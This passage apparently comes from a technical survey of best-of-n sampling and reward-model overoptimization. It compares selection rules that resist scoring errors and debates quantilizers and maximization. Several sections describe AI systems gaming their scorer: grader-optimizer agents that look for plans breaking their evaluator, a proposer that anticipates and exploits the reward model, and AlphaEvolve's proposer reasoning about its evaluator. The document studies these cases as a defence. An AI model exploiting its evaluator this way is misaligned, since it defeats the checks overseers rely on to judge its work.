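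Other stopping rules aim only to save compute. *Optimal Stopping vs Best-of-N for Inference Time Optimization* (Kalayci, Raman and Dughmi, 2025) treats each sample as a box that takes compute to open and contains a reward, the proxy score. If the distribution of scores is known, the best policy is to accept the first answer that scores above a fixed threshold, set so that the expected gain from one more sample equals the value of the compute it uses. According to a formula in *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (2026), such a policy matches the mean score percentile of best-of-n with (n + 1)/2 samples on average, or 32.5 when n is 64. The accepted answer is a random draw from the answers that score above the threshold, so this policy is also a quantilizer.

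In practice the distribution is unknown. Kalayci and colleagues' method learns it during sampling, and it matched the reward-model scores of best-of-n with 15% to 35% fewer samples. But it cannot detect when a high score is wrong. In the example above, it would return a worthless answer every time if the threshold were at the 95th percentile. Yano and colleagues compared the accuracy of the two approaches at equal average compute. At 64 samples per problem, their rule reached 32.2% and the best cost-based variant reached 32.3%. At 1,024 samples, the figures were 33.9% and 32.2%.

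### Where a chosen budget goes wrong

Using the same n for every question can lower average quality. Suppose the scorer is perfect on half the questions, so that Q(u) = u, but on the other half the top-scoring 5% of answers are worthless. The best single n is 6, which gives an average quality of 0.73. Drawing 64 samples for the first half and 4 for the second would raise the average to 0.80. To do this, a developer must be able to tell the two kinds of question apart in advance and have labels for each. *AdaBoN* (2025) also varies the budget by prompt, but it aims to raise the reward model's score, so it could spend extra samples where the scorer is easiest to exploit.

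A rare error that calibration missed is harder to guard against. Gui and colleagues advise against extending a rising curve beyond the size of the measured pool. Yano and colleagues' rule depends on such extrapolation, since it predicts the extreme scores from the ordinary ones. The fitted distributions usually won't reflect a top-scoring wrong answer that the base policy produces once in 1,000 samples. Once such an answer appears, stopping doesn't help, because the answer already has the top score.

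The rule without labels can also treat a group of wrong answers as the correct ones, for example if the base policy makes the same plausible mistake in 30% of its answers and the reward model gives that mistake high scores. In most of the 11% of cases where incorrect answers had the higher mean score, they also had the wider spread, so a fit that separated the two groups would never trigger early stopping and would give the same result as plain best-of-n.

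In 1.4% of all cases, correct answers had a lower mean score than incorrect ones but a wider spread, so the rule could stop just before accuracy recovered. Requiring a gap of at least 1 point between the two means cuts this share to 0.4% and still covers about four-fifths of the cases where stopping could help. But the standard deviation of scores ranged from about 0.6 to 8.6 across reward models, so a 1-point gap is large for some models and small for others.

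The two fitted groups may not correspond to correct and incorrect answers. If the base policy is right 2% of the time, all 32 samples will be wrong in about half of cases, and both groups will then contain only wrong answers.

Labels would expose a common mistake of this kind, because the quality curve would drop at the score percentiles where answers with the mistake fall. But a mistake that affects only one question in fifty hardly changes a curve averaged over all questions, so best-of-n sampling with an n chosen from that curve will still return wrong answers to the affected questions.

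## Selection rules that resist errors in the score

A small n keeps most overrated answers out of the pool, but also keeps out good ones. The alternative is to draw a large pool and change the selection rule so that a single overrated answer doesn't automatically win.

### Softening the maximum

Soft best-of-n draws n answers and returns one of them at random, favouring those with higher scores. *Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) gives each answer a chance of being returned proportional to $e^{r/T}$, where r is its score and T is a temperature that the developer sets. The method is close to plain best-of-n when T is near zero, and raising T makes the choice more random until all n answers are about equally likely.

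Suppose five answers score 0.75, 0.65, 0.60, 0.45 and 0.20. With T = 0.1, the rule returns the top answer 61% of the time and the second 22%. An answer with a narrow lead is therefore no longer certain to be returned, and the rule takes no more compute than ordinary best-of-n.

The exponential still gives outliers a lot of weight. If the base policy produces those five scores equally often and, very rarely, an answer that scores 1.0, soft best-of-n with a large pool makes the rare answer about 37 times as likely. In Hsu and colleagues' tests, the accuracy of soft best-of-n rose and then fell as n grew, much like that of plain best-of-n.

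Best-of-Poisson, from Khalaf and colleagues, makes the number of samples random. It draws a number from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, adds one, and runs ordinary best-of-n with that many answers. Averaging over the possible pool sizes gives the winner's score percentile the density

$$(1+\mu u)\,e^{\mu(u-1)}$$

This is close to the exponential curve that gives the highest win rate at a given KL divergence. The developer can also adjust μ smoothly, while n has to be a whole number. But the gain is small, since plain best-of-n is already within half a percentage point of the optimal win rate at n = 4. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, describe the improvement as limited for much the same reason. The rule also gives no extra protection against rare disasters, because it can make an answer up to 1 + μ times as likely, and 1 + μ is also the average number of samples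 it draws.

### Using several scorers

If one reward model overrates an answer by chance, another may not. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste et al., 2023) proposes combining several reward models. The selector can rank answers by their average score or, more cautiously, by the lowest score any model gives.

Averaging removes only the part of the error that differs between models. If each of k models has error variance σ² and any two models' errors have correlation ρ, the average has error variance

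$$\sigma^2\left(\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{k}\right)$$

Only the second term shrinks as k grows. In the earlier example, where quality and error are normal with variance 1, the best of 1,000 answers has an average quality of 2.29 with one scorer. Five scorers with independent errors raise this to 2.96. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, five scorers raise it only to 2.56, and adding more can't raise it above 2.65.

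Taking the lowest score from several reward models doesn't help when they all share the same error. Suppose five reward models all overrate confident answers with citations. Each scores the false answer about autumn leaves between 8.5 and 9.0, and the best correct answers between 7.3 and 7.9. Selecting by either the average or the minimum score then picks the false answer. Yu, Wu and Block cite a 2023 study by Eisenstein and colleagues, *Helping or Herding?*, which found that ensembles reduce reward hacking but don't eliminate it.

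Ensembles also take a lot of resources to train. Training one good reward model can take about as many resources as training the language model, and Yu, Wu and Block note that organizations usually train only one for each domain.

### Staying close to the other answers

A strange answer usually looks unlike the rest of the pool. Jinnai, Morimura and colleagues (2024), in *Regularized Best-of-N Sampling with Minimum Bayes Risk Objective for Language Model Alignment*, add a bonus for similarity, and pick the answer with the highest value of

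$$r(y)+\beta\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_{y'}\text{similarity}(y,y')$$

The sum runs over all n answers in the pool. The similarity of two texts is the cosine of the angle between the vectors that represent their meanings. If an odd answer leads by 0.1 points but its average similarity is 0.4 while a rival's is 0.7, the rival wins for any β above 1/3.

Penalizing answers that are improbable under the base policy, the obvious alternative, barely improved on plain best-of-n. A text's probability is a poor guide to its meaning. "Yes I will do it" and "Yes I'll do it" count as entirely different texts, and the surprisal of 128 answers to one question about Broadway actors ranged from 627 to 5,870 nats. Average similarity was clearly lower for answers farther from the centre of the pool, while log probability hardly changed.

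Jinnai and colleagues tested the similarity bonus with up to 128 answers per prompt on general instructions and on two sets of prompts about helpfulness and harmlessness. They used three weak reward models as proxies and a stronger one, Eurus, to measure true quality. On the general instructions, the proxies' rankings had correlations of only 0.32 to 0.40 with those of Eurus. The bonus beat plain best-of-n in most settings. It had little or no advantage when they instead measured quality with a reward model whose rankings had a correlation of 0.66 with the proxy's.

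The developer has to tune β, although about 10 prompts were enough to find a good value. Comparing every pair of answers also takes time that grows with the square of n, which Yu, Wu and Block consider impractical even for moderate pools. With cosine similarity, the developer can instead scale the answers' vectors to equal length and compare each one with their average, which gives exactly the same bonus in time proportional to n.

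A more serious weakness is that the bonus favours common answers, right or wrong. On a hard problem where only one answer in a hundred is correct, the correct answer may well differ from most of the others and so receive a smaller bonus.

### InferenceTimePessimism

InferenceTimePessimism, a rule from Huang and colleagues, attains the best possible guarantee on average quality. It sets a threshold λ on the score, weights each answer by how far its score exceeds λ, and then accepts or rejects answers at random according to their weights. A setting β controls how cautious the rule is.

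The weights must average 1 over the pool, which determines λ:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}\max\!\left(\frac{r_i-\lambda}{\beta},\,0\right)=1$$

With the same five scores and β = 0.1, the amounts by which answers exceed λ must add up to 5 × 0.1 = 0.5. If all five answers counted, λ would be (2.65 − 0.5)/5 = 0.43. The lowest score, 0.20, is below that, so the program drops it and tries again with four, which gives λ = (2.45 − 0.5)/4 = 0.4875. The score of 0.45 is now too low, so the program drops it as well. With the remaining three, λ = (2.00 − 0.5)/3 = 0.5. All three scores exceed this value, so it is the final λ.

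The program then goes through the answers in the order the base policy wrote them. It accepts each with probability equal to its weight divided by M, the weight that a perfect score of 1 would get. Here M = (1 − 0.5)/0.1 = 5.

| Score | Amount above λ | Weight | Chance of acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 2.5 | 50% |
| 0.65 | 0.15 | 1.5 | 30% |
| 0.60 | 0.10 | 1.0 | 20% |
| 0.45 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
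| 0.20 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

The program returns the first answer it accepts. With five answers, it rejects them all 28% of the time, but with 30 answers drawn from a policy that produces these scores equally often, that chance falls to about 0.1%. If it rejects every answer, the theoretical version draws one more answer at random and returns it. In the experiments, the program instead returned the plain best-of-n winner.

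Once n is large enough, further samples make the estimate of λ more precise and make it more certain that the program accepts an answer, but they don't make it favor high scores more strongly. In the example, no answer can become more than 5 times as likely as under the base policy, even a rare one with a perfect score. For scores between 0 and 1, this factor never exceeds 1 + 1/β, which is 11 for β = 0.1. The average scoring error on returned answers therefore stays below √11 times the root-mean-square error on ordinary answers, while the corresponding limit for best-of-n grows as √n.

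With the values from the earlier regret example (a coverage coefficient of 10 and a root-mean-square error of 0.01), the best β is about 0.003. Ignoring constants, the upper bound on the loss is then about 0.09, compared with 0.31 for best-of-n with its best n. Achieving this bound takes roughly 3,300 samples. A developer would also need to know the coverage and the error to calculate β, and usually knows neither.

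The guarantee is a lower bound on performance, so accuracy can still fall toward that bound as n grows. Huang and colleagues saw small drops in accuracy when β was low, which they attribute to the program falling back on best-of-n after rejecting every response.

They tested the rule on school mathematics, competition mathematics, and college-level questions in mathematics and chemistry, with about 20,000 answers per question. The next table shows results for Mistral 7B with a weak reward model, OASST, and a stronger one, ARMO-RM. Each figure is the relative change in accuracy compared with a single answer.

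| Task and reward model | Best-of-8,192 | InferenceTimePessimism |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, OASST | −12% | +4% |
| MATH, OASST | −20% | +10% |
| GSM8K, ARMO-RM | +64% | +53% |
| MATH, ARMO-RM | +102% | +91% |

With the weak reward model, the cautious rule produced a small gain where best-of-n produced a loss. With the strong one, it gained less than best-of-n, though the difference on MATH is within the noise. The comparison favours the cautious rule, because the table uses its best β but fixes n at 8,192 for best-of-n. Huang and colleagues say that best-of-n with a well-chosen n performs about as well as the cautious rule. They expected this, since the two rules have nearly the same guarantee when answers are either right or wrong.

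### A random pick from the top

Sriraman and Block derive a simpler rule, which draws n answers, keeps the top 1/M by score, and returns one of those at random. With M = 4 and 1,000 answers, it picks at random from the top 250. When n is at most M, the rule is the same as best-of-n.

This is a quantilizer, but its derivation differs from Taylor's. It comes from maximizing the average score minus a penalty on any probability that exceeds M times the base policy's. With a large enough penalty, the solution is to sample from the top 1/M of the base policy's distribution, ranked by score. The sampled version is within 1/n of that policy in total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the two policies in the probability of any event.

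In Sriraman and Block's bound on win rate, the part due to scoring errors depends on M and not on n, so a bigger pool can't increase it. Against an opponent stronger than the base policy, the rule needs more samples to converge, because the remaining sampling error shrinks as $\sqrt{M/n}$ instead of 1/n. They also construct cases where InferenceTimePessimism, even with its best β, does far worse on win rate than this rule. They offer proofs but no experiments, and they expect plain best-of-n to remain the usual choice wherever people don't need performance to be maintained as n grows.

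A bound that doesn't grow with n doesn't protect against a bad choice of M. In the example where the top 5% of answers are worthless, M = 16 gives an average quality of 0.62 with 4 samples but 0.19 with a very large pool, below the 0.45 of a random answer.

### Penalizing unfamiliar answers

The rules so far treat a reliable high score the same as one given to unfamiliar text, where the reward model may be wrong. "Caution", from Yu, Wu and Block, tries to detect the unreliable scores. A reward model converts an answer into a long list of internal numbers, called features, before scoring it. The researchers train a small second network to predict those features, using only ordinary answers from the base policy. Its predictions are worse on text unlike its training data, so a large error suggests that the score is unreliable. The selector subtracts a multiple of the squared error from each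 answer's score and picks the answer with the highest result.

The idea reverses a technique from reinforcement learning called curiosity, which rewards an agent for reaching states that a network predicts badly.

The tests used Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct as the base policy and OASST as the reward model. The small network learned only from answers to GSM8K's training questions, so the other two tasks test how well the penalty transfers. BIG-Bench Hard is a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, many of them outside mathematics.

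| Selection by | GSM8K, best n → n = 512 | MATH-500, best n → n = 512 | BIG-Bench Hard, best n → n = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3% → 71.5% | 11.5% → 8.5% | 17.3% → 1.7% |
| Penalty alone | 81.3% → 80.3% | 13.6% → 11.9% | 22.9% → 22.1% |
| Both | 82.6% → 81.1% | 12.3% → 10.1% | 18.5% → 11.0% |

On GSM8K, combining the penalty with the reward model beat the reward model alone by 3.3 points, even at the reward model's best n. On the other two tasks, the penalty worked better alone, which amounts to picking the most typical answer. Those results are therefore better evidence of how badly OASST did than of how to use it safely.

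Some of the benefit probably comes from format. In one example, OASST ranked a long, wrong solution first out of 1,000, even though it did not follow the instruction on how to present the final answer. The penalty moved it to 996th place. On a different question, the penalty moved a short, correct and properly formatted solution from 976th place to first.

Making the small network larger improved its predictions of the features but lowered accuracy on GSM8K, because it also predicted the features of unusual answers well. Accuracy also depended on which features the small network learned to predict. When it learned to predict the output of a random network instead, accuracy at n = 512 never exceeded 75%.

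Caution needs only prompts for training, not labels, and calculating the penalty takes about as much compute as running the reward model. Yu, Wu and Block also prove that it beats best-of-n in a simplified linear setting, where all of the reward model's errors lie in directions that ordinary answers don't take. The proof therefore assumes the condition that makes the penalty work.

### Setting the boldness from the scores

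Hsu and colleagues argue that the best amount of caution differs between prompts. Their rule, Best-of-Tails, looks at how closely the top scores crowd together near the maximum. When high scores are rare, it behaves like soft best-of-n and pursues them. When many answers score near the maximum, it spreads its choice more evenly. (They call the crowded case "heavy-tailed", which is not the usual meaning of rare but extreme values.)

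After rescaling scores to lie between 0 and 1, the program takes the top K answers, where K is about √n, and compares their distances from 1 with that of the next answer down:

$$\hat\kappa=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\log\frac{1-r_{(K+1)}}{1-r_{(i)}}$$

Here $r_{(1)}$ is the highest score. With the five scores above, K = 2, and the distances from 1 are 0.25, 0.35 and 0.40. The estimate is the average of log(0.40/0.25) and log(0.40/0.35), or about 0.30. The program converts this to a number α between 1 and 2 by the formula

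$$\alpha=1+\frac{\hat\kappa}{\hat\kappa+\kappa_0}$$

where κ₀ is a setting. With κ₀ = 0.1, α is about 1.75. An α of 1 gives the exponential weights of soft best-of-n, and an α of 2 gives weights that rise in a straight line with the score. With T = 0.1, the rule returns the top answer 29% of the time and the bottom one 8%.

That is much more cautious than InferenceTimePessimism, which returned the top answer half the time and never returned the bottom two. They differ because the straight-line weights in *Best-of-Tails*, as written, have no threshold λ. With these weights, the method returns the top answer of the five at most 28% of the time, however low the developer sets T.

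The tests covered three mathematics and science benchmarks, three base policies and four reward models, with up to 1,024 samples. As the number of samples grew, the accuracy of plain and soft best-of-n typically rose and then fell, while the cautious rule's accuracy levelled off early. Best-of-Tails reached a higher peak accuracy than the cautious rule and avoided the decline. The missing threshold might explain part of the cautious rule's early levelling off. If so, these tests understate how well Huang and colleagues' version performs.

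Best-of-Tails needs no extra model or labels to estimate α, but Hsu and colleagues warn that the estimate is noisy with fewer than 50 samples. More seriously, the estimate measures the scores, not their errors. Many answers near the maximum score may mean that the base policy has found many ways to exploit the scorer, or that the question is easy and most answers are right. In Gui and colleagues' audit, the spread of the top scores was a poor predictor of trouble.

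### Against best-of-n with a good n

The next table compares the rules on the example where the top 5% is worthless. The proxy score is the percentile itself, and each rule uses its best setting.

| Rule | Best setting | Average quality |
|---|---|---|
| Soft best-of-n, very large pool | T = 0.22 | 0.59 |
| Best-of-Poisson | 4.5 samples on average | 0.60 |
| Plain best-of-n | n = 4 | 0.62 |
| InferenceTimePessimism, very large pool | β = 0.13 | 0.65 |
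| Random pick from the top, very large pool | top 31% | 0.69 |

The gaps are modest, and two of the rules do worse than plain best-of-n with only four samples. The random pick does best because it doesn't favor the worthless answers at the very top over the good ones just below. With a perfect scorer, plain best-of-n with a very large n would do best.

Experiments support the same conclusion. Sriraman and Block read Huang and colleagues' experiments as mostly favouring plain best-of-n with a well-chosen n over InferenceTimePessimism, because it was either more accurate or needed fewer samples. Caution's 3.3-point gain on GSM8K is the clearest exception, but it was measured with one small base policy and a weak reward model.

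The stronger case for these rules is convenience. In plain best-of-n, n sets both how much of the base policy's range the pool covers and how strongly selection favors high scores. InferenceTimePessimism and picking at random from the top-scoring answers separate the two, so a developer can draw as many answers as the budget allows and tune only how cautiously the rule selects. Tuning still requires labels, as choosing n does, but the harm from a wrong setting doesn't grow with the budget, as it can with a wrong n.

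### A common mistake that every scorer shares

These rules all guard against answers that are rare, unusual or scored very differently by different scorers, but they don't help with a common, ordinary-looking mistake that every scorer overrates.

Suppose 60% of the base policy's answers to a question contain the same plausible mistake, 30% are correct and 10% are irrelevant. Suppose also that every available reward model gives the mistaken answers 0.9, the correct ones 0.8 and the irrelevant ones 0.2.

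| Rule | Chance of returning a correct answer |
|---|---|
| Random answer | 30% |
| Soft best-of-n, T = 0.1, very large pool | 16% |
| InferenceTimePessimism, β = 0.1, very large pool | 13% |
| Plain best-of-4 | 3% |
| Random pick from the top half, very large pool | 0% |

An ensemble doesn't change the result, because its members agree. A similarity bonus makes the result worse, because the mistake is the most typical answer in the pool. Caution doesn't penalize the mistake more than other answers, because the small network was trained on many answers like it. Making the first two rules more cautious only moves the result back towards 30%, the rate with no selection.

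A cleverer rule of the same kind can't avoid this. Suppose a second question has the same answers and scores, except that the answer scoring 0.9 is right and the one scoring 0.8 is wrong. A rule that uses only the answers and their scores must choose in the same way on both questions, so any gain on one is a loss on the other. Huang and colleagues' lower limit on regret applies to every such rule, however many samples it draws. Telling the two questions apart requires information that the scores don't contain, such as a person's label or the result of a checker that tests the answer directly.

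## Whether sampling-based selection differs in kind from taking the maximum

Best-of-n chooses only among answers that the base policy has already written, whatever selection rule it uses. A true maximizer would take the highest-scoring of all possible texts, and most of the older warnings about flawed goals are about maximizers. How far those warnings apply to a developer who draws 64 answers and keeps one depends on whether best-of-n is a weak maximizer, whose failures grow with n, or a procedure that lacks some of a maximizer's failures at every n.

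### The case for degree

With unlimited samples, best-of-n is a maximizer. Suppose one text has the highest score, and the base policy generates it with probability p. Best-of-n returns it with probability $1-(1-p)^n$, which approaches 1 however small p is. For small p, the chance is about 63% at n = 1/p and 95% at n = 3/p, and the procedure does not change in kind at any n along the way.

A single scale can also measure both procedures. Eliezer Yudkowsky measures optimization power by how small a target a process hits within a space of possibilities, as Abram Demski explains in *Selection vs Control* (2019). Landing in the top half of the options counts as 1 bit, in the top quarter as 2 bits and in the top 64th as 6 bits. For best-of-n, the winner's average is

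$$\frac{1}{\ln 2}\left(1+\frac12+\dots+\frac1n\right)\text{ bits}$$

This is 3.0 bits for 4 samples, 6.8 for 64 and 10.8 for 1,000. A single random answer gets 1.4 because it sometimes lands near the top by luck. Going from 64 samples to 128 adds 0.99 bits, and each later doubling adds almost exactly 1.

The largest density ratio is a simpler measure. Choosing among n samples makes an answer at most n times as likely as it is in a single draw. That is an increase of at most log₂ n bits, and the limit rises by one bit each time n doubles. On the same scale, a text with probability p corresponds to log₂(1/p) bits.

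| | Bits |
|---|---|
| Supplied by best-of-64 | 6 |
| Supplied by best-of-60,000 | 16 |
| Supplied by a billion samples a second since the Big Bang | 88 |
| Needed for a one-in-a-million disaster | 20 |
| Needed for a nonsense string with probability $e^{-200}$ | 289 |
| Needed for the string that Kwa and colleagues found by direct search | 1,933 |

On this view, best-of-64 and the argmax differ only in the number of samples searched. Matching the argmax can take far more samples than anyone could draw, but a large budget can easily turn up a disastrous output that occurs once in a million samples.

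### A quantilizer as a maximizer with few bits

In 2021 a critic of quantilizers took the bits argument further, claiming that a quantilizer is practically the same thing as a maximizer that can only consider strategies with short descriptions. More exactly, there is supposed to be a modest constant c that makes two statements true for any goal:

- A maximizer that considers every strategy with a description of up to n + c bits does at least as well as a quantilizer with $q = 2^{-n}$.
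- A quantilizer with $q = 2^{-(n+c)}$ does at least as well as a maximizer that considers every strategy with a description of up to n bits.

The proof that the maximizer can match the quantilizer uses a fixed random-number generator to list strategies drawn from the base distribution D. About one in $2^n$ of them is in the top $2^{-n}$ fraction, so a list several times $2^n$ long almost certainly contains one. Specifying its position takes a few more than n bits. This is the same procedure as best-of-n, where picking one of 64 listed answers takes 6 bits.

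But the description must also specify D. If D is a language model with 7 billion parameters stored at 16 bits each, writing it out takes 112 billion bits. The constant is modest only if the maximizer can use the language model without those bits counting toward the length of the description.

The proof that the quantilizer can match the maximizer needs the stronger assumption that D gives every strategy with an n-bit description a probability of at least $2^{-(n+c)}$. The best of these strategies then has enough probability that the quantilizer's top fraction contains only that strategy or better ones. The assumption is reasonable if D consists of random programs, but it fails if D imitates people.

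Suppose that the strategy "build a maximizer and hand it the task" has a 30-bit description and the highest score, but that people would choose it only once in $10^{15}$ tries. A maximizer with 30 bits chooses it every time, while a quantilizer with $q = 2^{-30}$ chooses it about once in a million tries. The quantilizer would need another 20 bits to match the maximizer, and more for a strategy that people find even less natural, so no fixed number of extra bits is enough for every strategy.

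Description length can be measured by D itself, so that a text with probability p has a length of log₂(1/p) bits. This repairs the proof but makes the maximizer useless. A good 200-token answer with a surprisal of 1 nat per token has a length of 289 bits. A maximizer limited to 6 bits could never return it, while best-of-64 routinely returns answers like it. Selecting among the 64 samples contributes only 6 bits, and the base policy generates the rest without regard to the score.

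One reply to the critic gives the example of people who steer a robot by joystick to make coffee and succeed about half the time. A quantilizer that picks from the top quarter of their attempts does better than they do. It is equivalent to an imitator of people combined with a superintelligence that can output only 2 bits.

The critic concluded that quantilizers are a failure, because MIRI had already considered making AI systems safe by restricting their inputs and outputs and was not satisfied. But the danger of a few bits of selection depends on the options. Using six bits to pick among 64 human-like answers can multiply expected harm by at most 64. Using six bits to pick among 64 short programs has no such limit, because nobody would have run most of those programs otherwise. The argument does establish that the selecting part of a quantilizer is a limited maximizer, but not that the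 two are equally dangerous, because it shows they are equivalent only in their scores.

### The case for kind

One argument that sampling-based selection differs in kind from taking the maximum is that n is finite. Best-of-n makes no answer more than n times as likely as it was under the base policy, and an exploit with probability p takes 1/p samples on average to find. Another is that the candidates don't depend on the score. If a developer replaces the scorer after the base policy has written its answers, the pool stays the same.

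Best-of-n is insensitive to flaws in the scores of texts that the base policy rarely writes. Suppose someone tampers with the scores of a set of texts that the base policy writes with total probability δ. Given the same pool of n samples, the original and altered scorers can pick different winners only if the pool contains one of those texts, which happens with probability at most nδ. For a million samples and δ = 10⁻²⁰, that is at most one in 10¹⁴. By contrast, raising a single text's score above all others changes a maximizer's output with certainty, however improbable the text is under the base policy.

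This weakens the argument from the limit. A property can hold at every finite n and fail in the limit, as insensitivity to sufficiently rare flaws does. Still, nδ grows smoothly, so someone who sees only a difference in degree can accept all of this. The two sides agree on every number, and in practice they would expect different results only from exploits too improbable for any budget to reach. For those exploits, "different in kind" seems the better description.

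*Edge instantiation* gives a reason to care about the distinction by citing Russell's observation that maximizing some features pushes the unconstrained ones to extremes. Sampling pushes them much less. Suppose that, for the smile-counting goal, size and score are normally distributed with a correlation of −0.5, so that smaller smiles tend to score higher. The best of 64 designs then has smiles 1.2 standard deviations smaller than average, and the best of 60,000 has smiles about 2.1 standard deviations smaller, which is noticeably small but not microscopic.

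The article considers a few possible solutions, including "limited optimization", a design in which no stage drives anything to an extreme. Best-of-n with a small n and an ordinary base policy looks like a candidate. But a single strongly optimizing stage can undermine the design, such as a plan-suggesting algorithm that optimizes hard to save disk space. In best-of-n, the base policy suggests the plans, so a small n helps only if the base policy isn't itself optimizing hard for something.

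The article also argues that a patch's success on weak systems is poor evidence that it will work on stronger ones. A weak system may look well behaved only because it can't yet reach the extreme options, and the patch may fail once it can. Others have disagreed about whether capable agents need to maximize at all.

### Selection and control

Demski thinks "optimization" covers two kinds of process. A selection process can try many options, get feedback on each and then output one. A filter is the most basic example. A control process, such as a heat-seeking missile, gets only one path through the world, so every decision along the way counts.

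By this classification, best-of-n and the argmax are the same kind of process. Demski describes a range of selection processes that depends on how hard it is to evaluate options. At one extreme, evaluation is so easy that the process checks every option and outputs the maximum. Best-of-n checks only n options, in a single pass. Demski adds that one pass of filtering has little power and that natural selection gets much more by repeating it.

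The essay also gives some support to the other side. Good search algorithms choose what to evaluate next, and Demski treats that choice as control because each evaluation uses resources and a wasted one can't be undone. Some algorithms also build a model of which options score well and use it to plan their next trial. Best-of-n, by contrast, draws each sample without regard to the scores of earlier ones.

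A language model that writes an answer token by token, without going back, looks like a controller in Demski's sense. Best-of-n then selects among that controller's outputs, and n measures only the selection. The bits the controller contributes are much harder to count, because there is no obvious unoptimized baseline to compare it with.

It is unclear how far we can rely on the distinction between selection and control. Demski calls it a conceptual cluster, admits to being somewhat confused about it, and suggests it may separate two ways of analysing a system rather than two types of system. A chess program, for example, selects among moves in its internal search and also controls the game it is playing. One reader thought it more important to separate systems that search internally from systems that merely behave as if they were optimizing. For best-of-n, that would mean asking whether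 the base policy itself performs a search.

### Designs that look for their evaluator's mistakes

Alex Turner and Garrett Baker (2022), in *Don't design agents which exploit adversarial inputs*, accept that the optimizer's curse varies in severity. Somebody choosing between three research projects might reject the best one because they were grumpy when they considered it, but they don't expect the mistake to be fatal. The curse is most severe for an agent that evaluates every possible plan. If people evaluate the plans, some sequence of actions will impair their judgement and make them report a huge score.

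But their main objection is to what the agent is trying to do. In their parable, one child wants to work hard and behave well. Another wants only to do whatever his mother would evaluate as working hard and behaving well. At first the two act alike. But the mother has a crush on the gym teacher and slightly overrates plans that involve spending time near him, so the second child gradually starts to choose those plans. As he gets cleverer, he studies how she evaluates plans and looks for plans that break her procedure.

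Turner and Baker call an agent like the second child a grader-optimizer. They later clarified that the term covers only agents that mainly or solely optimize the grader's output, not every agent that uses a grader. Turner's follow-up essay applies the argument to agents that pursue a person's approval across a wide range of actions.

Best-of-n fits this definition awkwardly because the selector only maximizes the score, while the base policy may not be optimizing for it at all. It is as if the first child wrote 64 honest essays and a fallible mother picked her favourite. She will sometimes pick one she overrates, but the child didn't write it to fool her. The essay's argument is therefore a strong objection to some base policies but a weak one to selection with a small n.

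The essay is also sceptical of quantilizers because it is unclear which base distribution and threshold to use, and whether any threshold would give mostly good plans if every plan were equally likely. Language models partly resolve this problem. A comment under *Explained simply quantilizers* suggests training a policy that the developer believes is safe, estimating a score cutoff from its samples, and resampling until an output clears the cutoff. That policy is a far better base distribution than a uniform one, though the developer may be wrong to believe it is safe.

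In the LessWrong discussion of the essay, Wei Dai asked whether an agent that rules out large parts of the plan space isn't still maximizing over what remains. People search only a limited amount and still invent or join cults fairly often. An AI as capable as a whole society might have to search as much as that society does, and would then run into as many harmful ideas. Dai also worried that an AI that doesn't approximate the argmax would lose to one that does.

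Turner answered that people usually consider about three plans, and that most of the planning happens in the habits of thought that produce them. Turner also argued that a reflective agent would avoid plans likely to fool its own evaluation, because searching for them wastes effort and leads to bad results. Dai was sympathetic but thought the conclusions were stronger than the arguments. Another critic made a point more relevant to best-of-n, which is that considering only two or three plans doesn't make an agent safe, because the plans aren't random and their safety depends on the process that generated them.

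Another commenter suggested that realistic planners would use something like softmax, the rule behind soft best-of-n, and so avoid selecting for noise. Dai replied that if a flawed goal scores one option far above the others, softmax picks it almost every time. With two options whose scores differ by ten times the temperature, it picks the higher-scoring one 99.995% of the time. Softmax therefore helps with small errors in the score but hardly at all with huge ones.

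### Three questions for any search method

These arguments suggest asking whether a method's density ratio is bounded, whether its proposals adapt to the score, and whether the proposer itself models the scorer.

| Method | Largest density ratio | Do proposals adapt to the score? | Does the proposer model the scorer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | n | No | Only if the base policy already does |
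| Beam search | $b(K/b)^T$, which grows exponentially with the number of steps | Partly | Only if the base policy already does |
| Evolutionary search with a language model | No useful limit | Yes, through the prompt | Sometimes |
| Training on scores | No general limit | Yes, through the weights | It can learn to |
| Direct optimization of the text | No limit | Yes, at every change | It has the scorer itself |

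Beam search is the intermediate case. The verifier's scores determine which beginnings to continue, but the base policy still writes every step. In the earlier example with 64 candidates per round, the limit is 18 bits, compared with 6 for best-of-64. Step-level search therefore has the same kind of limit as best-of-n, but the limit is too loose to be very reassuring.

Evolutionary search has no useful limit, because earlier winners change the prompt, and in AlphaEvolve's guard puzzle the proposer also began to reason about the evaluator.

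Training is harder to classify. If the model imitates best-of-4 winners perfectly, each round adds 2 bits, and the total can be found by counting rounds. Real training generalizes beyond the winners, so its total can't be found this way. A developer who then takes the best of four answers from the trained model can truthfully report a density ratio of at most 4, but only relative to that model.

Direct optimization is like the maximizer on all three questions, even when it falls far short of the maximum. The search by Kwa and colleagues reached only a moderately high score, but it did not use the text's probability under Llama. The amount of optimization and the type of search can therefore vary independently. A weak direct search can return text that best-of-n would never produce, while best-of-n with a large n can reach a higher score with fluent text.

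The case for a difference in kind is strongest for best-of-n with a base policy that ignores the scorer, because such a policy has a small, known cap and its proposals don't adapt. The case is weaker for beam search and very weak once selected outputs influence later proposals.

### When the proposer anticipates the scorer

In best-of-n, the base policy generates candidates without seeing their scores, but a capable model can predict what will score well and write accordingly. Selection still makes exploits at most n times as likely as they are under the base policy, but this limit offers little protection when that base rate is no longer small.

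Suppose an ordinary base policy writes an answer that exploits the scorer once in a million tries. Best-of-4 returns one at most four times in a million. A policy that anticipates the scorer might write one in 20% of its tries, so a pool of four would contain at least one 59% of the time. If exploits outscore everything else, best-of-4 would also return one 59% of the time. The density ratio between best-of-4 and its base policy is below 4 in both cases.

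The proposer may also select among drafts itself. For example, a model might consider 1,000 drafts in its private reasoning and write down the one it expects to score best. If its predictions have a correlation of 0.8 with the real scores, and both are normally distributed, its single answer scores as well on average as the best of about 130 ordinary drafts. That is roughly 7 bits of selection at n = 1. A developer who takes the best of four such answers and counts only samples would record 2 bits, missing the selection already made within each answer.

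Anticipation also undermines a common reason for trusting selection, which is that judging an answer is easier than writing one. Turner and Baker point out that judging may not be easier when the generator knows how the evaluator works and designs its proposals to defeat it.

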